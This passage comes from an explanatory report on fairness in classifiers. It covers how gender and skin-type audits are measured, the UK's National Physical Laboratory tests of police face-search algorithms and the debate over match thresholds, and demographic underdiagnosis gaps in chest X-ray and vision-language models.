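Aslam and colleagues then tried six ways of correcting the networks, including training on artificially darkened or blurred pictures and giving more weight to rare subgroups. None worked best in every case. Training on altered pictures raised ViT-B/16's worst subgroup accuracy on FairFace from 71.4% to 77.4%. Combining altered pictures with more frequent sampling of rare subgroups lowered ResNet-50's worst subgroup accuracy on the same collection from 71.7% to 68.6%. A method that concentrates on the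 subgroup with the largest errors cut ResNet-50's gap on UTKFace from 26.4 to 16.7 points, but nearly a third of that reduction came from a fall in overall accuracy. Because the subgroups were so small and the study used a single random seed, differences of a few points between the corrections mean little.

### Are these the right categories?

An audit by sex and skin type takes both categories for granted. Buolamwini and Gebru themselves call the division into male and female "reductionist" and point out that it does not cover transgender identities. The companies offered only two labels and did not explain whether they meant gender identity or biological sex. An audit of such a program can't usefully measure its error rate for non-binary people, because neither label is correct for them.

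The skin labels are also rough. Three of the six Fitzpatrick types describe people who would be seen as white, leaving three for everyone else. The dermatologist judged skin from photographs instead of using the scale's questionnaire or a measuring instrument. Buolamwini and Gebru nevertheless preferred skin type to race, because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and people whom Americans call Black have many different skin colours.

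These objections limit what the audit covers, but they don't overturn its main finding. Random errors in the skin labels would mix the two groups and usually make the gap look smaller than it was. Mistaken sex labels could explain Microsoft's result only if about a fifth of the darker-skinned women were mislabeled, even though the researchers had the women's names and titles. A year later, the next version of Microsoft's classifier also matched nearly all of the same labels.

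Letting people describe themselves solves part of the problem. Xiang and colleagues object that guessing race and gender from pictures can entrench stereotypes and harm people who are mislabeled. FHIBE therefore records participants' self-reported ancestry and pronouns, with six pronoun categories, although it keeps the Fitzpatrick scale for skin. Finer categories describe people better but divide the sample into smaller groups.

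Self-description cannot settle whether a program should infer gender from faces. A company could equalise its errors across all four subgroups and still assign every non-binary person a label they reject.

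## Police face searches in the United Kingdom

A mistaken police face search usually harms someone other than the person in the search photograph, because it can make a suspect of a stranger whose picture the police already hold. A gender classifier's mistake instead mislabels the person in the photograph.

British police run most of these searches after a crime. Software compares an image of an unknown suspect, for example from CCTV or a phone, with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The database holds more than 19 million photographs, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that the software lists the most similar faces, an operator checks them, and any match goes to the investigating officers.

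### How a search becomes a classifier

The software scores every photograph in the database for similarity to the submitted picture and returns the highest-scoring ones. Without a threshold, it always returns a list, even if the person isn't in the database. A threshold turns the search into a match or no-match classifier, because the software then returns only photographs that score above the threshold, and an empty list means "no match".

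The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures such a search with two rates. The laboratory (NPL) is the UK's national measurement institute.

- The **true positive identification rate (TPIR)** is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person.
- The **false positive identification rate (FPIR)** is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return anyone at all.

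TPIR works much like an ordinary TPR, but FPIR differs from an ordinary FPR because it depends on the size of the database. Each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If every comparison has the same small probability f of a false match, independently of the others, then for a database of N photographs

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

At one threshold, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) measured an overall false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 2.7% on about 180,000 photographs, which corresponds to one false match in 6.6 million comparisons. At the same false match rate per comparison, a search of 19 million photographs would return at least one wrong person 94% of the time. The actual figure would probably be lower because false matches cluster on certain faces, but an FPIR is hard to interpret without the size of the database.

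An ordinary FPR is calculated among the people the classifier judges, but for FPIR, NPL groups searches by the person in the submitted picture, who is not directly affected by a false match. An FPIR of 10% for Black women means one in ten searches for Black women who aren't in the database returns somebody else. The person returned is usually, but not always, another Black woman.

### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

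The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned NPL to test the algorithm that the Police National Database uses, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. The 401 volunteers, who were police cadets under 18 and people from acting and extras agencies, posed for custody-style portraits and less controlled pictures, including selfies. NPL ran 3,513 searches with a true match in the database and 3,914 without one. Nearly all of the about 180,000 reference images were real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

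With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Large differences between groups appeared once NPL applied a threshold. The table gives the FPIR at a threshold of 0.8.

| Person searched for | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| Everyone | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

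The 5.5% average for Black subjects does not reflect the rate for either Black women or Black men. The marginal error rates for the gender classifiers had a similar problem. The bottom row is also misleading, because women's higher overall FPIR comes entirely from Black women. Among Asian and white subjects together, the FPIR was about 1.2% for women and 1.8% for men.

A higher false positive identification rate (FPIR) makes a returned candidate a weaker lead. If half of all searches were for people in the database, 91% of the searches for Black women that returned someone would include the right person, compared with 99.9% for white women. If a tenth were, the figures would be 53% and 99%. Nobody knows the true share, because police run these searches when they don't know who the suspect is.

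The FPIR also varied with age. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for people aged 42 and over. This may be partly because three-quarters of the photographs in the database show people aged 40 or younger, so an older person's picture has fewer photographs of similar people to match by mistake.

American figures suggest the opposite pattern for age. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites a finding reported by the Federation of American Scientists. With the most accurate system in March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses these same regions and age bands in its continuing tests of face recognition algorithms.

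In both comparisons, Black or African women fare worse than white or European men, but in the American one, older women are the worst-served group. Any of NPL's broad age bands, small number of older volunteers or young database could have hidden a similar problem. The ratio of 358 is hard to interpret without the two rates used to calculate it, which could be 35.8% and 0.1%, or 0.0358% and 0.0001%. Comparing the extremes of many narrow groups will also produce a larger ratio than comparing those of a few broad groups.

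### Moving the threshold

NPL repeated the calculation at five thresholds. A stricter threshold nearly eliminates false matches, but the algorithm then misses more people who are in the database.

| Threshold | TPIR: Asian | TPIR: white | TPIR: Black | FPIR: Asian | FPIR: white | FPIR: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 91.3% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
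| 0.80 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.9, there is no FPIR gap, but the TPIR is 11 points higher for Asian subjects than for Black subjects. At 0.8, the TPIRs are nearly equal, but the FPIRs differ. An auditor would call the algorithm fair at 0.9 if they looked only at false matches, or at 0.8 if they looked only at missed matches.

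The two gaps harm different people. When a search misses a match, the police treat the person as if their photograph were not on file, which has little effect on that person but may leave a crime unsolved. A false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion.

Below a threshold of 0.8, the assessment of fairness also depends on whether the auditor compares the rates by difference or by ratio. At 0.8, the FPIR for Black women is about 25 times the rate for Black men, and the difference is 9.5 points. At 0.7, the rates are 71.6% for Black women and 26.8% for Black men, so the ratio falls to 2.7 but the difference grows to 45 points. Someone who reported only the ratio could present the lower threshold as fairer, even though it exposes far more people to false matches.

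### The dispute over a stricter threshold

Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. NPL delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it in October for publication. By then the police had tried a stricter threshold and abandoned it. Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian* obtained documents showing that forces had successfully lobbied to reverse the change after complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects.

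The police lead for the database defended the decision in a statement quoted by DESIblitz, saying that police chiefs had gone back to the original threshold to protect the public from people who could cause harm, and had reissued training and guidance to manage the bias.

A stricter threshold removes wrong candidates as well as right ones, which weakens the complaint about fewer suspects. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 lowered the overall true positive identification rate from 99.0% to 97.4% and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from 2.7% to 0.2%. On those pictures, the police would have lost fewer than 2 in 100 findable people and avoided more than nine-tenths of the false matches. For Black women, the FPIR fell from 9.9% to 1.2%.

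The police could reply that a CCTV still is usually worse than a volunteer's portrait. Poor pictures tend to lower the scores of true matches, so a strict threshold would miss more suspects in real cases than in the test. This is a good reason to test the thresholds on CCTV images, but it doesn't justify choosing the looser one without that test, because the number of names on a list doesn't show how many are correct.

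The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only about a week before it became public. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, called the bias "concerning" and "in-built".

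### Who the police search for

NPL's rates weight searches for each group equally, but the police search for some groups more often than others. NPL therefore recalculated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The table uses a threshold of 0.7, and the first column of figures is calculated from the arrest numbers in NPL's report.

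| | Share of arrests | Share of wrong candidates, equal searches | Share of wrong candidates, searches follow arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

When searches follow arrests instead of being equal across groups, white men's share of the wrong candidates rises from 4% to 29%, and Black women's falls from 37% to 9%. NPL therefore concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect candidate lists more than algorithmic bias does. The effect is clearest with no threshold. Each group supplies between 13% and 20% of the wrong candidates when searches are equal, but white men supply 47% when searches follow arrests.

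The algorithm is still biased, and a search for a Black woman is much more likely to return the wrong person than a search for a white man. Black women account for 1% of the searches in the last column but 9% of the wrong candidates, while white men account for 69% of the searches and 29% of the wrong candidates.

The result changes if the auditor instead measures the risk to the people in the database, who are the ones who could become suspects. NPL's database contains roughly equal numbers of photographs from each group, so the last column also shows the relative risk for a single photograph. Although the algorithm disadvantages Black women per search, the police run so many more searches for white men that a white man's photograph is about three times as likely as a Black woman's to come up as the top wrong candidate.

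Neither figure applies directly to the Police National Database, which is unlikely to be balanced. If its photographs followed the pattern of arrests, about 69% would show white men. The software would then compare a picture of a white man with far more similar faces than it did in the test, so the FPIR for white men would rise relative to the rates for other groups. Arrest figures are also only a proxy for searches, and they reflect police decisions as well as crime, as they did in the COMPAS dispute.

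### What "not statistically significant" can establish

NPL considers an algorithm equitable if it meets any one of three conditions: performance doesn't vary between groups, the variation isn't statistically significant, or it has no consequences for the people affected. An algorithm can meet the second condition more easily in a small test, where even a large gap may not reach significance.

This test had 60 Black women and 51 Black men. Each volunteer supplied about ten pictures, so there were nearly 600 searches without a true match for Black women. These searches were not independent, because a woman who resembles somebody in the database in one picture will often do so in another. If they had been independent, the standard error of the 9.9% rate would be 1.2 points. NPL reports 2.6 points, about what 130 independent searches would give.

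At threshold 0.8, the gap between Black women and Black men has a 95% range of about 4 to 15 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The 25-fold ratio is much less certain because the 0.4% rate for Black men has a standard error of 0.3 points. If the true rate were 0.1%, the ratio would be roughly 100, and if it were 1%, the ratio would be roughly 10. The 0.04% rate for white people seems to come from a single false match.

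Other gaps are harder to judge. At threshold 0.9, the algorithm found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. NPL did not count this 7-point gap as significant because its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the algorithm treated both groups alike, was 0.051, above the cut-off of 0.05. The true gap could be from about zero to 14 points. A test with this many volunteers would usually miss a real gap of 5 points.

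At a threshold of 0.85, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) found the variation in the false positive identification rate (FPIR) too small to be considered significant. But the rate was 1.2% for Black women, 0.4% for Asian men and 0.0% for everyone else. If false matches cluster at 0.85 as they do at 0.8, the test would have needed around 150 Black women to distinguish a rate of 1.2% from zero. The test therefore doesn't establish whether the system is fair at 0.85.

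If the nearly 600 searches were independent, finding no false matches would be compatible with a true FPIR of up to 0.5%. Allowing for repeated pictures of the same women raises that limit to about 2%. Both limits apply to searches of 180,000 photographs, and the national database has about a hundred times as many.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office plans to replace Cognitec's algorithm with one from the French company Idemia as part of a new service called Strategic Facial Matching. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same volunteers and nearly the same database. Idemia's scores run into the thousands, so its thresholds can't be compared with Cognitec's. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody when the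 person wasn't in it, so error rates did not differ between groups.

NPL lowered the threshold until false matches appeared, to see how such errors would be distributed. The table compares the FPIRs with Cognitec's.

| Person searched for | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2212 | Idemia at 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
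| White | 0.04% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

Idemia's algorithm distributes its errors much more evenly across groups than Cognitec's. At a threshold of 2010, Idemia's false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about twice as high for Black subjects as for white subjects, while at a threshold of 0.8, Cognitec's is more than a hundred times as high for Black subjects as for white subjects. Black women still have the highest FPIR in both tests.

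NPL tested all six combinations of ethnicity and sex together at 2010 and did not count the differences as significant (p = 0.068). For Cognitec, it had compared Black women directly with Black men, and the same comparison here gives a p-value of about 0.03. Testing six groups together guards against picking out a gap that arose by chance, but it is less sensitive to a gap between two of them. There was good reason to check this pair separately because NPL had already singled it out in the Cognitec test.

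How well the perfect result would hold up in the national database depends on the database's size and the quality of its pictures. The size may be manageable, since raising the threshold by about 480 points, from 1860 to 2343, cut the FPIR from 10% to 1%. If every further 480 points cut it tenfold again, a threshold of 3500 would give an FPIR of around 0.4% on a database a hundred times larger. This is a rough extrapolation, but it gives some reason to expect the algorithm to work well on good photographs.

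Poor pictures are a greater concern. The volunteers' photographs were generally sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. If blurry CCTV pictures lower the scores of true matches, the police would have to miss more suspects or lower the threshold into the range where false matches occur. The missed matches might also be unevenly spread. When NPL raised the threshold to 7727, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. This difference was significant and in the opposite direction from Cognitec's at 0.9.

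On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that a new, independently tested algorithm was proven to be "highly accurate and without bias". Forces can start using it in 2027. The announcement doesn't name the algorithm, but the description fits Idemia's. If it is Idemia's, "without bias" overstates the result, because NPL found no errors on good photographs within a range of thresholds but significant differences by age, sex and ethnicity outside that range. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the new algorithm is much more accurate than the old one and much fairer when it makes mistakes.

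### The inspection and the planned law

Until the replacement arrives, the human check is the protection against false matches. The official *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says the police were confident their training and procedures protected the public from the bias. NPL assessed only the algorithm, so it did not test that claim. The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) to examine how forces used face searches and whether the bias had affected anyone.

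The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to CaraComp, forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That percentage includes both correct and incorrect matches, so it doesn't measure how well the searches worked. Inspectors found that some officers had placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without enough other checks. Some forces kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes more people to false matches.

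Forces also didn't always record their searches. Without a record, nobody can find out whether a false match made someone a suspect, so a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the bias did no harm. Russell Webster, who writes a blog on drugs and crime, reports that a face search was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. The case shows that human checks can fail, but a single case can't establish whether the algorithm's higher error rate for Asian people was the cause.

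Live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, raises similar concerns. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live system after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. In a live search, a false match affects the passer-by who was scanned, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is calculated for the people who bear the error. The same is true when an officer photographs someone in the street and searches for a match. Idemia's algorithm may also be used for these searches.

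The Home Office now plans to require by law that any such technology the police use undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

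The announcement doesn't specify how large a gap would fail the test or how many people a test must include. A rule that required only "no significant difference" would be easiest to pass with a small sample. A more useful rule would require error rates for combined groups such as Black women, with margins of error, at the threshold the police use and on pictures like those they submit.

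## Chest X-ray classifiers and missed disease

A false positive in a police search can bring an innocent person under suspicion. Chest X-ray classifiers often predict "no finding", meaning the image shows no sign of disease, so a false positive here is a sick patient declared healthy. If a hospital used such a classifier to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first, that patient would wait longer for treatment.

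### What counts as a positive

Other chest X-ray classifiers look for one disease at a time, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). For these classifiers, a missed disease is a false negative rather than a false positive.

| The classifier looks for | False positive | False negative | Rate of missed disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding" | Sick patient declared healthy | Healthy patient flagged as sick | FPR |
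| One disease | False alarm | Patient with the disease missed | 1 − TPR |

If 500 patients are sick and a "no finding" classifier labels 50 of them healthy, its false positive rate (FPR) is 10%. A group with a higher FPR is worse off here because a larger share of its sick members miss out on care.

Which patients count as missed also depends on which of the two kinds of classifier is used. If a patient has an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, a classifier for enlarged hearts makes an error if it misses the enlarged heart, but a "no finding" classifier makes no error as long as it doesn't label the patient healthy, even if it detected only the fluid.

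### Whose disease the classifiers missed

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, call the false positive rate for "no finding" the underdiagnosis rate. They consider underdiagnosis potentially worse than confusing one disease with another, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician who can correct the mistake.

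The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on each of three public datasets and on all three combined. Software extracted the labels for most of the images from radiologists' reports. The network's only input was the images. For every group, the researchers used the same threshold, which they chose to maximise the F1 score, a measure that balances precision against the true positive rate (TPR). The table shows which sex and which age group had the highest underdiagnosis rate.

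| Dataset | Source | Images | Sex missed most | Age missed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston hospital | 371,858 | Female | Under 20 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 223,648 | Female | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | US National Institutes of Health | 112,120 | Male | Over 80 |
| All three | | 707,626 | Female | Under 20 |

MIMIC-CXR also records patients' race and insurance. The network missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients, and in patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and most often in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Groups defined by more than one trait often had higher rates of missed disease than the broader groups they belonged to, although the smallest of them did not consistently have the highest rates.

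The exception, ChestX-ray14, comes from a research hospital that admits patients whose illnesses its doctors are studying. Only 1% of its images are of people over 80, so the result for that age group is uncertain.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer healthy patients flagged as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as evidence that the network was biased towards labelling patients in those groups as healthy. If it had simply read their images badly, it would have made more errors of both kinds for them.

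The network's "healthy" labels were correct more often for women than for men, and more often for young patients than for older ones, so comparing the reliability of the labels reverses part of the result. Fewer young people in the data were sick, so error rates and predictive parity conflicted, as they had for COMPAS.

### Does prevalence explain the gap?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) object in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that a single threshold produces different error rates in groups with different base rates, even if the link between images and diseases is the same in every group. This objection is familiar from COMPAS. In CheXpert, 9% of Black women over 40 are labelled "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40.

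Suppose an X-ray has features that are four times as common in healthy people as in sick ones. If it comes from a Black woman over 40, the odds that she is healthy rise from 9:91 to 36:91, a probability of 28%. If it comes from a Black woman under 40, they rise from 21:79 to 84:79, or 52%. A classifier that can detect age from the image and labels patients healthy when this probability is above 40% would label only the younger woman healthy, so if both women are sick, it would miss only the younger woman's disease.

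Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already answered part of this objection in their 2021 paper. They argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because a sick patient who waits longer is worse off whatever the reason.

The two sides also differ on the remedy. Bernhardt and colleagues say that resampling, reweighting or adjusting thresholds can correct gaps caused by prevalence. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accept that separate thresholds could equalise the FPR but warn that this might create large gaps in false alarms. The hospital would also need to know each patient's group, and the thresholds for small combined groups would be unreliable.

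More recent evidence from another task fits the prevalence explanation. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* tested a network that detects obstructed airways in chest X-rays. The labels came from the ratio in the title, which is measured with a breathing test, so they don't depend on a radiologist noticing disease in the image. The network's TPR was 32 percentage points lower for Asian patients than for white patients, and 46 points lower for patients aged 18 to 44 than for those aged 65 to 74. Obstruction was less common in both groups with the lower TPR, and they also had fewer false alarms.

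### Similar ranking, different errors

A gap in error rates can arise because the classifier distinguishes sick from healthy patients less well in one group, or because that group's scores are higher or lower overall. Better thresholds can help only with the second problem. The **AUROC** separates the two problems. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, so it measures ranking and needs no threshold.

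*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compares 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine image networks with 13 findings such as pneumothorax. Each model had one threshold for all groups, set to detect 80% of positive cases in the validation data. A positive prediction means that the model reports the finding, so an FPR gap is a gap in false alarms. The table compares the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates within each hospital.

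| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant TPR gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant FPR gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median FPR gap | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Median FPR gap expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |

The threshold seems to be a large part of the problem. The racial group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest TPR, as one would expect if its scores were lower overall. However, the TPR gaps within each hospital were not significant, so the study doesn't establish that these models miss disease more often in one racial group.

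It also doesn't show that the models rank every group's images equally well. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of tests, so a smaller but medically important gap could have gone undetected. AUROC differed significantly by age within hospitals in 64 models, so separate thresholds would not fully solve the problem for age.

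Pooling all patients across hospitals made the racial gaps look larger, with a median FPR gap of 21 points. All the Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from CheXpert, so part of that gap was a difference between hospitals. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) had raised this kind of objection to the 2021 study.

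Lotfinia and colleagues also tested networks trained on racially balanced images and an untrained network with random weights. They trained a simple classifier on each network's output to predict the X-ray findings, and the racial gaps still appeared mainly in the false positive rate. Balancing the images used in the first stage of training is therefore unlikely to remove the gap.

Other evidence suggests that ranking may differ too. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a test in which Glocker and colleagues measured Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR, at a threshold that gave an overall FPR of 20%. J was 7% to 8% lower than the average across groups for women on "no finding", and 11% to 12% lower for Black patients on fluid around the lungs. J changes little near its maximum as the threshold moves, so a shift in scores alone may not explain these differences.

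### When the records miss disease too

All these rates depend on the recorded labels, and doctors may have overlooked disease more often in one group, as in the example of the skin clinic's old records. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the 2021 study drew its training and test images at random from the same datasets, so any such bias would affect both sets of labels.

For example, groups A and B might each have 1,000 patients, 500 of whom are sick. The records are correct for group A, but in group B doctors overlooked 100 of the sick patients and recorded "no finding", which is again the positive class. One classifier copies the doctors' mistakes, while another detects the overlooked patients as well as it detects other sick patients. Both give the same results for group A.

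| | Group A, either classifier | Group B, copies mistakes | Group B, detects overlooked patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as sick, declared healthy | 50 of 500 | 40 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Recorded as healthy, declared healthy | 450 of 500 | 540 of 600 | 460 of 600 |
| FPR on the records | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| TPR on the records | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Overlooked patients declared healthy | None overlooked | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
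| Real FPR | 10% | 26% | 10% |
| Real TPR | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The classifier that copies the mistakes satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels, but it classifies 130 of the 500 sick patients in group B as healthy, compared with 50 in group A. The classifier that detects the overlooked patients satisfies equalised odds on patients' true conditions but not on the recorded labels, because each overlooked patient it identifies counts as a false positive.

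Disease missed in the test labels can't by itself explain what Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. Such labels would make a fair classifier seem to flag too many healthy people in under-served groups, but the researchers found fewer apparent false alarms in those groups. Differences in disease prevalence could explain the result, as could a classifier that had learned the doctors' bias. The researchers acknowledged in the original paper that their labels might already contain such a bias, and warned that the network could amplify it.

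In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2021 study, asked a radiologist to read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding". Only 64.1% of the labels were correct. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

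With labels this poor, even a perfect classifier would appear to flag more than a third of healthy patients as sick. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* similarly notes that random label errors raise a group's measured error rate even if the classifier works no worse for that group. Errors in the oldest patients' labels may partly explain their apparently poor results.

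The radiologist read the reports but did not see the X-rays, so the check could catch software that misread a report, but not a doctor who had overlooked disease in the image. Software errors are an unlikely source of the racial gap, but the check can't rule out bias in the original diagnoses. Researchers would need fresh readings of the images or later medical results to test for that bias.

### Corrections that fail at another hospital

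Image networks can detect a patient's age, sex and race from a chest X-ray, and may use them as shortcuts for predicting disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to study these shortcuts. They measured the false positive rate for "no finding" and the share of cases missed for three diseases, at thresholds that maximised the F1 score. These rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

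To find out how much demographic information a network contained, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier to predict each patient's group from the network's internal features. Networks from which age was easier to predict had larger gaps between age groups for "no finding", with a correlation of 0.82. The corresponding correlation for gaps between the sexes in pneumothorax was 0.59. These correlations don't prove that the networks used the information to predict disease because, as the researchers note, a network can contain demographic information without using it.

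Several corrections worked well at the original hospital. Uncorrected networks missed an enlarged heart 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. Some corrected networks closed this gap and kept a similar AUROC. One method penalised the network whenever a second classifier could identify the patient's group from the network's features. For "no finding", however, smaller gaps came with worse calibration between groups and lower F1 scores. Zhang and colleagues had found that methods for enforcing equalised odds made performance worse for every group, a form of levelling down.

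The corrected networks often lost their advantage on data from other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared gaps at the original hospital with gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of disease and protected attribute. In five, the correlation was negative, so the networks that seemed fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, it was positive but weak. Overall accuracy carried over much more reliably, so a hospital can't assume a network is still fair just because it is accurate on the hospital's own patients.

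A "no finding" network trained on CheXpert shows how this can happen. At Stanford, its FPRs for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers tested it on MIMIC-CXR, the FPR rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

Choosing the network with the smallest fairness gap worked poorly for a developer who had data from only one hospital. Among networks with acceptable accuracy, those that contained the least demographic information had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average over 42 tests. This average doesn't guarantee a smaller gap at any particular hospital, so each hospital should still measure error rates on its own patients. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require validation on outside data before approving medical AI.

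### A vision-language model compared with radiologists

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so they can learn to recognise diseases from X-rays and their reports without anyone labelling each image. In theory this could avoid some human labelling errors, although the reports may contain the same biases.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested the vision-language model CheXzero. On 666 CheXpert images labelled by radiologists, its AUROC was between 0.917 and 0.938 for three findings, and it performed about as well as three other radiologists or better. The researchers compared how often the model and the radiologists missed each finding in different groups, setting the model's threshold to maximise Youden's J on validation data.

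The model had larger gaps than the radiologists by sex, age and race for all three findings. The difference between the model and the radiologists was especially large when comparing Black women with white men. This test avoids the problem of software-generated labels, but it includes very few Black women. They appear in 2.6% of CheXpert images overall, so about 17 of the 666 test images would show Black women if the test set had the same mix. Only those with the finding count towards the rate of missed disease, so a single image could change that rate by many percentage points.

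The published p-values, one of which is below 10⁻²⁰⁰, greatly overstate the certainty of these comparisons. They probably come from comparing many resampled versions of the same images, so drawing more resamples would make them smaller. The comparison also depends on the model's threshold. Radiologists make their own trade-off between missed disease and false alarms, and the model's gaps might be different if its threshold were set to match that trade-off.

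MIMIC-CXR has more data on Black women, with 55,611 images of Black patients. On this dataset, the model labeled sick patients healthy more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40, and especially often if they were Black women. Among women, the false positive rate for "no finding" was about 20 points higher at ages 18 to 40 than over 80. However, the dataset's disease labels came from software, and the model had trained on images and reports from the same dataset. The researchers also had no radiologists' readings to compare with the model's on MIMIC-CXR, so these results can't show whether radiologists would have had smaller gaps.

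They also tested the model on 48 findings in PadChest, a Spanish dataset. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 findings, and the gap between the youngest adults and patients over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. The largest gap by sex was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a published 95% range of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed that finding. If half were of women, the standard error would be about 6 to 10 points, so the correct range must be much wider.

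CheXzero could also identify demographic groups better than radiologists. On 480 images, a simple classifier using CheXzero's features had an AUROC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients and 0.83 for Black women. Three radiologists did only slightly better than chance at judging race. Adding a patient's group to the text prompt reduced CheXzero's gaps between groups for some findings but not for pneumonia.

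Training CheXzero without disease labels did not consistently make it fairer. Its gaps between groups were smaller than those of a conventional network of similar accuracy on MIMIC-CXR, but generally larger on data from other hospitals.

### General-purpose models

Many newer models can write a radiology report or answer questions about an image. As in résumé screening, a model may have small gaps between groups only because it does badly for everyone. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found small gaps in report quality for several general-purpose and medical models, including Google's MedGemma, but their reports were much worse than those of the best models.

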